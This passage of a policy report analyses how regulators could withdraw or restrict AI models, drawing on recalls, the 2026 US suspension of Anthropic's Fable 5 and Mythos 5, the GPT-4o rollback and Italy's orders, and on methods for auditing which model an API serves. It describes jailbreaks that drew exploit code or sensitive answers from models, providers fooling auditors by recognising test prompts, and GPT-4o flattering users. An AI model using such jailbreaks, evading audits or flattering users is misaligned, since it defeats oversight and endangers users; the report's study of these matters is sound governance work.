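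Counts of notices don't show how many employers obeyed them, and the evidence on disobedience comes from prosecutions. HSE's news bulletin *Worker has leg amputated following fall* (2025) includes the case of a construction firm fined £165,000 after ignoring a prohibition notice at an apartment building. Inspectors served nine notices, five of them prohibition notices, on Nofax Enterprises over a single London site. The company was later ordered to pay £88,812.68 for safety offences after repeated poor compliance, according to a UK government press release. A few cases can't establish a compliance rate, but they show that enforcing a prohibition notice sometimes takes a further inspection and a prosecution.

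Even without a compliance rate, there are good reasons to expect prohibition notices to work better than recalls. The inspector usually deals in person with whoever controls the work, whereas a recall depends on tracing absent owners. Only the employer has to act, and an inspector who returns a week later can see whether, for example, prohibited scaffolding is still in use.

Gordons' *The HSE issues first ever Prohibition Notice* (2026) reports that in July HSE used a prohibition notice to stop an occupational health company from providing health surveillance, because unqualified staff might miss early signs of serious disease. The notice stopped a service, and the feared injury was indirect. That makes a notice against a hosted model's operator a little less far-fetched, although the link between running a model and a stranger's use of it in an attack is still much weaker.

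### Which of these conditions hold for AI models

Recalls worked best when the supplier could reach nearly every user. The provider of a hosted model can reach almost all of its users, and shutting down the service withdraws the model without any action from them. The dryer recall relied on owners to respond, and 80,000 of them ignored 15 messages.

Downloaded models pose a worse problem than the dryers did. The number of dangerous dryers fell on its own, because old machines break and people buy new ones. Model files don't wear out, and anyone who has one can copy it. Most users will presumably move to better models in time, but someone who keeps an old model for its ability to break into networks has no reason to switch.

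Recalls also depend on owners' motives. A person with a faulty dryer wants to avoid a fire at home, yet about one in five of those surveyed knew of the repair and did nothing. When a model is dangerous because it can attack hospitals, the danger falls on people other than its holder. The holders whose copies matter most want the dangerous ability, and even a well-written recall notice will only help them identify which file to keep.

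A recall also needs a fix that works. The developer of a hosted model can change its classifiers overnight, but a classifier that blocks most attacks and misses some could easily lead to the same argument as the modified dryers did. A regulator would be unwise to rely on the developer's own incident data, as OPSS largely had to. It could instead test the corrected service through the API, which is much easier than buying 28 second-hand dryers to inspect, as OPSS did. The developer of a downloadable model can also publish a safer version, but users have to choose to install it.

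The effect of a recall also depends on what people can use instead. Owners of recalled Whirlpool dryers could get a new one, but some Philips patients had no safe alternative and had to keep using the faulty machine. Most customers of a hosted model could switch to a competitor's, or the developer could restore an earlier checkpoint. Users of a downloaded model have plenty of substitutes but don't need one, because their old copy still works.

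A developer abroad that offers a hosted model may lack a reason to obey a recall or prohibition notice. Whirlpool had a reason because it employed people in Britain and wanted to keep selling appliances here. Builders have one because HSE can send an inspector back to the site.

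## Hosted AI models that have been withdrawn or restricted

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it far faster than Whirlpool could recall its faulty tumble dryers. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, 16 hours after launch, because it was posting abuse. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it generated false information. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that both were withdrawn so early that few people had built anything on them. Developers have since restricted models with far more users, sometimes because a government ordered it.

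### From limits on one user to full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues divide deployment corrections into full shutdown and limits on who can use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes. Their scheme covers only hosted models because they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable once people can download the weights.

Every request to a hosted model passes through servers run by the developer or a cloud company before it reaches the model's weights. The request comes from an internet address, usually includes an account name or key, and specifies which model the sender wants. The server's operator can block it based on any of these details.

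The developer can limit who uses a model by blocking accounts, IP addresses or whole countries, or by refusing everyone except those on an allowlist. This works well for people with their own accounts but badly for people who reach the model through another company's product. A bank's assistant, for example, may send thousands of customers' questions under a single API key, so the developer would need the bank's help to find the one customer who is misusing the model.

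Frequency limits cap how many requests an account can make in an hour, or how many people or applications can use the model. A cap does little to stop someone who needs one dangerous answer, but it can severely limit an agent that makes thousands of requests while searching a network for weaknesses. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly cap after a long period of safe use. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now run continuously, and some people use them to steal trade secrets. The company restores the cap but exempts customers such as emergency services. The model never changed, so an order that named a checkpoint would not have addressed the cause of the danger, which was the higher cap.

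Restrictions on features are more varied. A developer can shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, which makes it less reliable on long tasks. It can stop customers from training their own variants, or use a classifier to block answers that look like malicious code. It can also retrain the model to refuse certain requests. Retraining takes longer, produces a new checkpoint, and usually steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.

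A developer limits how its model is used partly through contracts, for example by banning safety-critical uses and closing the accounts of customers who break the rule. It can also disconnect tools such as a web browser. This is easy when the tool runs on the developer's servers but much harder when the customer runs it, because the developer then sees only the text sent to and from the model.

Shutting down a model can mean blocking requests to it, cutting power to the machines that run it, or deleting its weights. The developer can reverse a block on requests in minutes. Deletion is permanent if no copies survive, and it would rarely help a regulator, who may need the model for testing. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a moratorium, under which a model stays offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

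A company that shuts down a model on its own may lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators or industry standards may have to give developers a reason to shut a model down.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards meant to prevent hacking and block sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners to find and fix software flaws. There were around 50 of these partners, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

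According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that the US government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic placing both versions under export controls. The company would need a licence to supply them outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply.

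Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm on a Friday in Washington (10:21pm in London). The New Statesman (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to respond. That night, Anthropic disabled both versions for all customers worldwide, including Americans.

The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had to block access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. US export law can treat a foreign employee's use of a controlled technology as an export, even when the employee works in the United States. If an American firm's engineers shared a tool built on Fable 5, Anthropic would see the firm's API key but not whether the engineer using the tool was British.

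Officials may have intended the total shutdown from the start. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that they had wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the danger. If so, they used export control because it was the law available to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note for clients, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

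A UK order could avoid the nationality problem by referring to users' location. Developers can usually estimate which country a request comes from, as the restrictions on Grok for UK internet addresses showed.

Neither of Anthropic's posts about the suspension explains what happened to conversations and tasks already under way. In general, each message to a hosted model is a separate request, so a conversation cannot continue once the server rejects requests for that model. An agent halfway through a long job would stop at its next step, perhaps leaving files half changed. Software using the model through the API would get an error, unless its makers had programmed it to switch to another model.

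Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so many customers could switch. But Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for indirect use of Fable 5 too. Some software requests a model by an alias that automatically points to the newest version, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without having chosen it. Greenberg Traurig also warned that a cloud service might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it, and that companies might need to check a replacement model against contracts and sector rules.

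### The evidence and Anthropic's objection

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round some of its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little that they could not already get elsewhere, at least through this technique.

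Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That supports its case, although this is Anthropic's account of their view.

The government published much less. The official who spoke to Axios said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. On that reasoning, a suspension could be useful even if Anthropic never found a complete fix, because it gave defenders time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would gain access, but treats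 this as unconfirmed because the sources are anonymous. *Lawmakers demand answers* (Duncan, 2026) reports that there was still no official explanation six days after the directive, and that members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask for one.

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing by AISI, the US government and others. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing a model over such a weakness would halt all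 new releases if the government treated every developer the same way.

This is a good argument against permanently withdrawing a model every time someone finds a jailbreak. It is less convincing against a short suspension while testers find out how broadly a new jailbreak works, because one that looks narrow at first may turn out to be broader. British law already makes this distinction for products such as toasters and medical devices, by letting authorities suspend supply on weaker evidence than they need for a lasting ban.

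Anthropic's complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because the company had to work out the government's concern from conversations and from a report it believed to be the basis for the order. By contrast, a British workplace inspector who stops a dangerous activity must specify in the notice what creates the risk, so the recipient knows what to correct or what to dispute in a tribunal. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

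### How the models came back

Talks in Washington the following Monday ended without agreement. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, starting with Anthropic's own services. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow.

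Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users get a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic did not change the core model, according to The Tech Portal. The fix therefore restricted one feature, whereas the government's order had withdrawn the whole model.

Anthropic claims that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which should help it notice someone making 100 attempts. But the 99% figure covers only one technique and comes from the company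 that built the classifier.

Anthropic acknowledged that the more cautious classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model performed worse than before. The classifier is an obvious possible cause, but the complaints do not establish that it was responsible.

Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for several promises from Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and help to write standards for later models. Anthropic also agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

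Far fewer people regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, American and foreign, when it announced Fable 5's return. A British security firm in the programme could therefore have waited longer than an American one. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners before the government intervened. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted organisations in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

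Anthropic also proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A UK authority could adapt these criteria to decide when to suspend a model. But it would need to do its own scoring, because Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

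### Effects and reactions in the UK

British users lost both versions along with everyone else. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain", and called for more "sovereign AI capability", meaning AI that Britain itself controls. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

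It is hard to say how much harm the suspension did in Britain. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the MP Al Carns said that British researchers were studying the model and British companies were testing it when a foreign government switched it off. He also mentioned hospitals. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and people who are still testing a model seldom depend on it. Most warnings at the time were about possible future suspensions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* described reliance on a foreign AI company as a single point of failure outside the control of British organisations and the British government. Kenneth Tiong Boon Kiat, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked his government about the same dependence, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

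The House of Lords discussed the suspension on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister said AISI had tested both versions before release. A peer replied that AISI had found ways round the safeguards, including some that might have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a law letting AISI delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the peer's account of AISI's findings. She said the government had advised British companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with the risks in their own sectors.

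The peer's account doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. The company conceded that narrow jailbreaks existed and claimed only that nobody had found a universal one. AISI and Anthropic could have agreed about the weaknesses but disagreed about whether they were serious enough to delay the release. In Britain, the developer had the final say on whether to delay.

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

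OpenAI restricted a model in April 2025 without being ordered to. It had finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour.

Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, which was quick but only reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT remained available throughout, and many users probably did not notice the switch.

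OpenAI's tests before release had missed the fault. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. It blamed the fault on a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when test results were good.

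A rollback is the least disruptive way to withdraw a checkpoint, but it requires a safe earlier version. Finding one was easy here because the update had introduced the fault. A rollback might not help in the hosted example of a model that can break into networks. If the model had this ability at release, every checkpoint since would have it too, and the developer would have to return to an older, less capable model.

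### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A fault ten days earlier had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The Garante issued the order before completing an investigation. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover if it did not comply.

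OpenAI could not comply with the Garante's order and keep serving Italians, so it blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, remained available there because the Garante had acted against OpenAI's service, not the model.

In April the Garante published a list of conditions. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a form for people to object to the use of their data for training, and a step asking users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block. The Garante had not asked for any change to what the model could do. Its conditions were therefore easier to check than a claim that a model can no longer help hackers, since anyone could see on the website whether the form was there.

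The Garante acted even faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Garante asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

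The order did not affect R1's weights, which remained free to download. Microsoft had added the model to its cloud catalogue the day before. An Italian company could therefore keep using R1 without sending anything to DeepSeek, and this would have addressed much of the Garante's concern about data going to China. The order would have achieved very little if the Garante had instead been worried about what the model could do.

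### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | Evidence | Speed | What came back, and on what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The Garante | A data leak and suspected breaches of privacy law | Blocked within about a day | The whole service after four weeks, with privacy information, a right to object and an age question |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | The Garante | The companies' refusal to accept that European law applied | Order two days after the first questions | No negotiated return within weeks, as there was for ChatGPT; the weights stayed available throughout |
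| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Users' complaints and the company's own review | Rollback began after three days and took about one more | The previous checkpoint, with a promise of better tests |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | An unpublished report of a jailbreak | Disabled the same night | Fable 5 after 19 days, with a new classifier and promises to the government; Mythos 5 for selected organisations |

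The decisions on ChatGPT in Italy, GPT-4o and the two Anthropic versions each took about a day or less to carry out. Restoring the service took weeks whenever a company and a government had to agree on conditions. A power that set out those conditions in advance might shorten the delay.

A UK order would probably resemble Italy's order against ChatGPT more than the American directive. Britain, like Italy, would be dealing with a foreign company that wanted to keep its customers there and could comply by blocking one country. DeepSeek's case shows that some companies will deny that the law applies to them. The Garante could also rely on a European law with large fines, and its complaints were about privacy. No foreign government in these cases ordered a developer to withdraw a model for being too capable, so they don't show whether a developer would obey such an order from Britain.

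These four cases are also poor evidence of how much harm withdrawal prevents. Nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July. Anthropic's tests suggest that the reported jailbreak would have given them little, though other jailbreaks might have given them more. Withdrawing the new version of GPT-4o had the clearest benefit, because people had already seen it behave badly and the old version flattered them less. But OpenAI published no count of people harmed or protected. The cases are all well known, and developers may have made many less publicised corrections that worked better or worse.

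### Users who depend on a withdrawn model

Withdrawing a model causes more disruption as more people build it into their work. Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days and the GPT-4o update after about the same time, but ChatGPT had been available for four months when Italy acted against it. ChatGPT is therefore the closest match to the hosted example, in which testers discover the danger three months after release.

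The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to study how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. They first found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy looked for ways round the block. A later version of the study, with a larger sample, found more mixed effects. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The block seems to have disrupted some people's work, though only briefly for most, and people in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN.

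People can also depend on a model in ways that productivity figures don't measure. When OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, it voluntarily removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat the older model as a companion, and the protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying customers within days.

Security teams have a stronger claim. City AM reports that dozens of cybersecurity experts, including staff at Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz, signed an open letter against the June directive. They argued that it could make Western networks less secure by taking advanced tools away from legitimate researchers. The Mythos 5 partners had been using the model to repair flaws before attackers could find them. They lost it for at least two weeks, while attackers could keep using whatever other tools they had. The directive probably did more harm than good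 if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed. If the jailbreak had opened up Mythos 5's full abilities to the public, two weeks without the model would have been a modest sacrifice for the security teams.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare to withdraw a model before they need to. Contracts should tell customers that the developer may restrict the model, and safety-critical customers should have a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator. A hospital that uses a hosted model to summarise patients' notes could go back to having doctors write the summaries, if enough doctors still had time. If an agent was adjusting drug pumps, the hospital would need some warning before the model stopped.

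An order could instead keep the model running for an allowlist of hospitals and security teams. The US government did something similar on 26 June, when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before the public regained access to Fable 5. But an attacker could use any exempt account to reach the model. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a developer considers keeping its model available to trusted customers during an emergency, then shuts it down for everyone because hackers could break into those customers' accounts.

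## Tests of how models change, and what is discovered, after release

The US directive of June 2026 named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were one model under two names with different safeguards. One name can also cover several models, in turn or at the same time, and the provider can change what customers get without telling them. An authority that orders a model off the market therefore has to describe the model exactly, and then check whether it has been withdrawn.

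### What one product name can cover

A hosted model's answer depends first on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the server loads. The provider may have quantised that checkpoint, storing its weights as less precise numbers so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Providers often add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that set the model's manner and limits. They may also use classifiers to check requests before they reach the model, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, or cap how much computing it can use for reasoning before it replies. Some services use a router to pick a model for each request, such as a small one for easy questions and a large one for hard ones.

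Any of these can change while the name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three occasions in 2025 when Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded Claude's answers that year. They went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Since July 2026, Opus 4.8 has answered customers' requests to Fable 5 that trip the new classifier.

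Developers deal with part of this problem by offering pinned versions, which often have a date in their names and are supposed to stay the same. Someone drafting an order can quote the pinned name, but has only the provider's promise that the model behind it won't change. Regulators who assess a model once tend to assume that the API will keep serving it, as Chauvin and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, and users have no practical way to check.

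### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of a set of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%.

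The fall in GPT-4's arithmetic was smaller than it looks. The June version called nearly all of the 1,000 numbers composite, and because half were prime, it got about half right. It had also stopped writing out its working, even though the prompt asked for it. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a change in how the model responded to instructions, and the June version may have kept more of the underlying ability than its score suggests.

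Both models are long out of date, and OpenAI openly labelled the March and June versions as different. The study still shows how much a model's behaviour can change in three months. A regulator's tests of GPT-4 in March would have been a poor guide to what it would refuse in June.

### Comparing a service with a reference sample

Chen and colleagues knew which versions they were testing, but customers often have only an API's answers to tell them whether it is serving the advertised model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the statistical question of whether two collections of text come from the same source. The tester gathers one collection from a trusted copy of the model, such as published weights running on the tester's own machine, and the other from the API.

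A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. For this reason the test compares whole collections. In the main version, the tester uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short snippet of Wikipedia, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each source. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The test statistic, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

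average match within the reference collection + average match within the API's collection − 2 × average match between the two collections

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If the API is serving the reference model, an answer from one collection and an answer from the other should also match at about 12, so the result should be about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new collections, recalculate the result, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a result of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

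In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically caught about three-quarters of the altered models. It could often detect fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text, because fine-tuning on one subject slightly changes what a model writes about others. The test was best at detecting when one model had been replaced with another. It did so every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded in about 75% of trials.

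Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each the address at which one company serves one model. The endpoints covered nine companies and four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result does not prove that anyone was cheating, because quantisation or a wrongly set option would also trigger the test. However, only two of the companies had disclosed changes of this kind. The paper declares that Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code is public, so a regulator could rerun the audit.

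*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models from the big developers. It found that one seller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically distinguishable from those of the official models. A withdrawal order would be hard to enforce against an unofficial reseller like this, since the authority might not know that the reseller existed or which model it was really serving.

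### Watching a service from day to day

A regulator could look for changes over time in the same way, by taking the reference sample from the API itself at an earlier date. Running Gao's test on one model every hour for a year would cost about $146. Chauvin and colleagues cut this to 14 cents in their 2025 study by sending the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Even a slight change to the weights tends to shift those probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach supplied them.

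Researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models served by hosting companies. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. Most of the 37 are therefore unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

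Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They look for prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model continues to vary between the two words, while a slightly altered model usually gives only one of them. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and eight changed. A public log confirmed that, in one case, Together AI had redirected requests for an exact version of a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

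Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.9 in the earlier study. The two studies followed different endpoints, mostly serving open-weight models, so neither figure is a good estimate for the largest developers' hosted models. But both suggest that an authority should not assume a service stays the same between inspections.

### Whether a regulator could confirm that a version has gone

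If a UK authority orders a developer to withdraw a checkpoint, the developer may say it has replaced it with another. To test that claim from outside, the authority needs a sample of the old checkpoint's answers from before the switch, because it doesn't have the weights. AISI could collect this sample while testing a model under its voluntary agreements, and storing it would cost little.

The tests are better at showing that a developer has ignored the order than that it has obeyed. If the new answers closely match the old sample, the developer has probably not made the switch. If they differ, something has changed, but it might only be the system prompt. Even if the developer has switched models on the accounts that the authority tested, the old checkpoint may still be running under another name, for other customers or through a cloud reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* gives a similar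 warning about the opposite use of the test, saying that a pass does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

An uncooperative provider can also cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises an auditor's prompts and sends only those to the model it is supposed to be serving. Another could send a small share of all requests to a different model. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much, because it can seldom give its exact size or version, and a line in the system prompt can make it name a different model. In the paper's experiments, Gao's test also did worse than originally reported, detecting quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

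A regulator could make cheating harder by using ordinary accounts and ordinary-looking questions. Newer methods may also help. *API-TAIL* (2026) tackles mixtures by looking for individual answers that seem out of place, since an honest provider's unusual settings should shift all the answers together. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, and its tests covered 16 commercial endpoints. Even so, a regulator that tested 30 services every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would expect a false alarm about every three days, so it would need to repeat a test before accusing anyone.

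The stronger methods need the provider's help. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed record of the software it has run, and Cai and colleagues think this might provide proof. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes audits based on cryptographic proofs that a provider computed its answers correctly. But proving that one answer came from the permitted checkpoint would not rule out another server running the banned one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both deployment corrections and the verification of systems that change over time as unsolved problems.

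The authority would do better to demand the developer's deployment records, make it an offence to falsify them, and use outside tests to check whether they are accurate. A complete shutdown is easier to confirm, because testers with UK addresses can request the model by every name they know and see whether they get an error.

### Naming a version or naming a capability

An order can specify a checkpoint or what the model must not be able to do for its users. These two kinds of order no longer cover the same thing once the developer changes something.

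| What the developer does | Order naming the checkpoint | Order naming the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a new checkpoint with the same ability | No longer applies | Still applies |
| Sells the same checkpoint under a new name | Still applies | Still applies |
| Adds a classifier that blocks the attacks | Still applies, although the danger has fallen | Stops applying if the service passes the test |
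| Gives a permitted older checkpoint better tools, so that it can now carry out the attack | Does not apply | Applies |

When an order names a checkpoint, the developer knows at once what to turn off. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the night it received the directive because it knew exactly which products the government meant. An order against "any model that can break into a computer network without human help" would also cover updated versions with that ability, but the developer might need weeks of tests to learn which of its models were covered. It would be unfair to prosecute a company for supplying a model before anyone had measured whether it had that ability.

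The authority could combine the two by ordering an immediate stop to named checkpoints and requiring any successor to pass a specified test before release, much like the pre-agreed change plans for medical devices. The test would have to target the dangerous ability. An identity test using Gao's Wikipedia prompts could find no difference between a dangerous service and one that the developer had properly fixed, because those prompts would never trigger a classifier for network attacks.

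### Why dangerous abilities come to light late

Testers find out what a model can do by getting it to try, which researchers call elicitation. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that has the ability can still fail if the testers use the wrong prompt, give it poor tools or stop too soon. After release, thousands of people try things that the testers did not, and some of these attempts succeed.

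In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early estimate of how much a finished model can be improved. They reviewed published techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it better, building software around it that breaks a task into steps, and generating many answers and choosing the best. For most of the techniques, they estimated that a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing in training to get the same improvement, and for some more than 20 times as much. Yet the techniques that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimate converts other people's benchmark results and is now three years old, so the multiples may not hold for current models. If they are roughly right, a skilled user can get capabilities close to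 those of the next generation of a model without training one.

Data from Chen and colleagues show that a prompt can have a large effect on a model's answers. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 27.0% of answers right on a puzzle about the digits of numbers when asked for the answer alone, and 83.6% when asked to work step by step. Another prompt, a well-known jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story, raised the share of sensitive questions it answered from 21% to 78%. A tester who tried only the plain version of each question would have underestimated both the model's ability and how often it could be made to answer sensitive questions.

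A model's test results also depend on the software around it. In another of their tests, GPT-4 had to search Wikipedia and combine what it found, and it got 1.2% of the answers right in March and 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the surrounding program could not read it because it was in the wrong format. A better program would have shown that the model could do at least some research, without any change to the weights. A regulator who saw only the March score might have concluded that it could not do any.

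More computing at run time can have a similar effect, because an agent that stops after an hour may look incapable of a task it would finish in five hours. AISI therefore has good reason to plot its network-attack results against the number of tokens a model used.

### AISI's 32-step network attack

The test closest to the danger in the hosted example is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. The model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which test separate skills. No model could complete these exercises before April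 2025.

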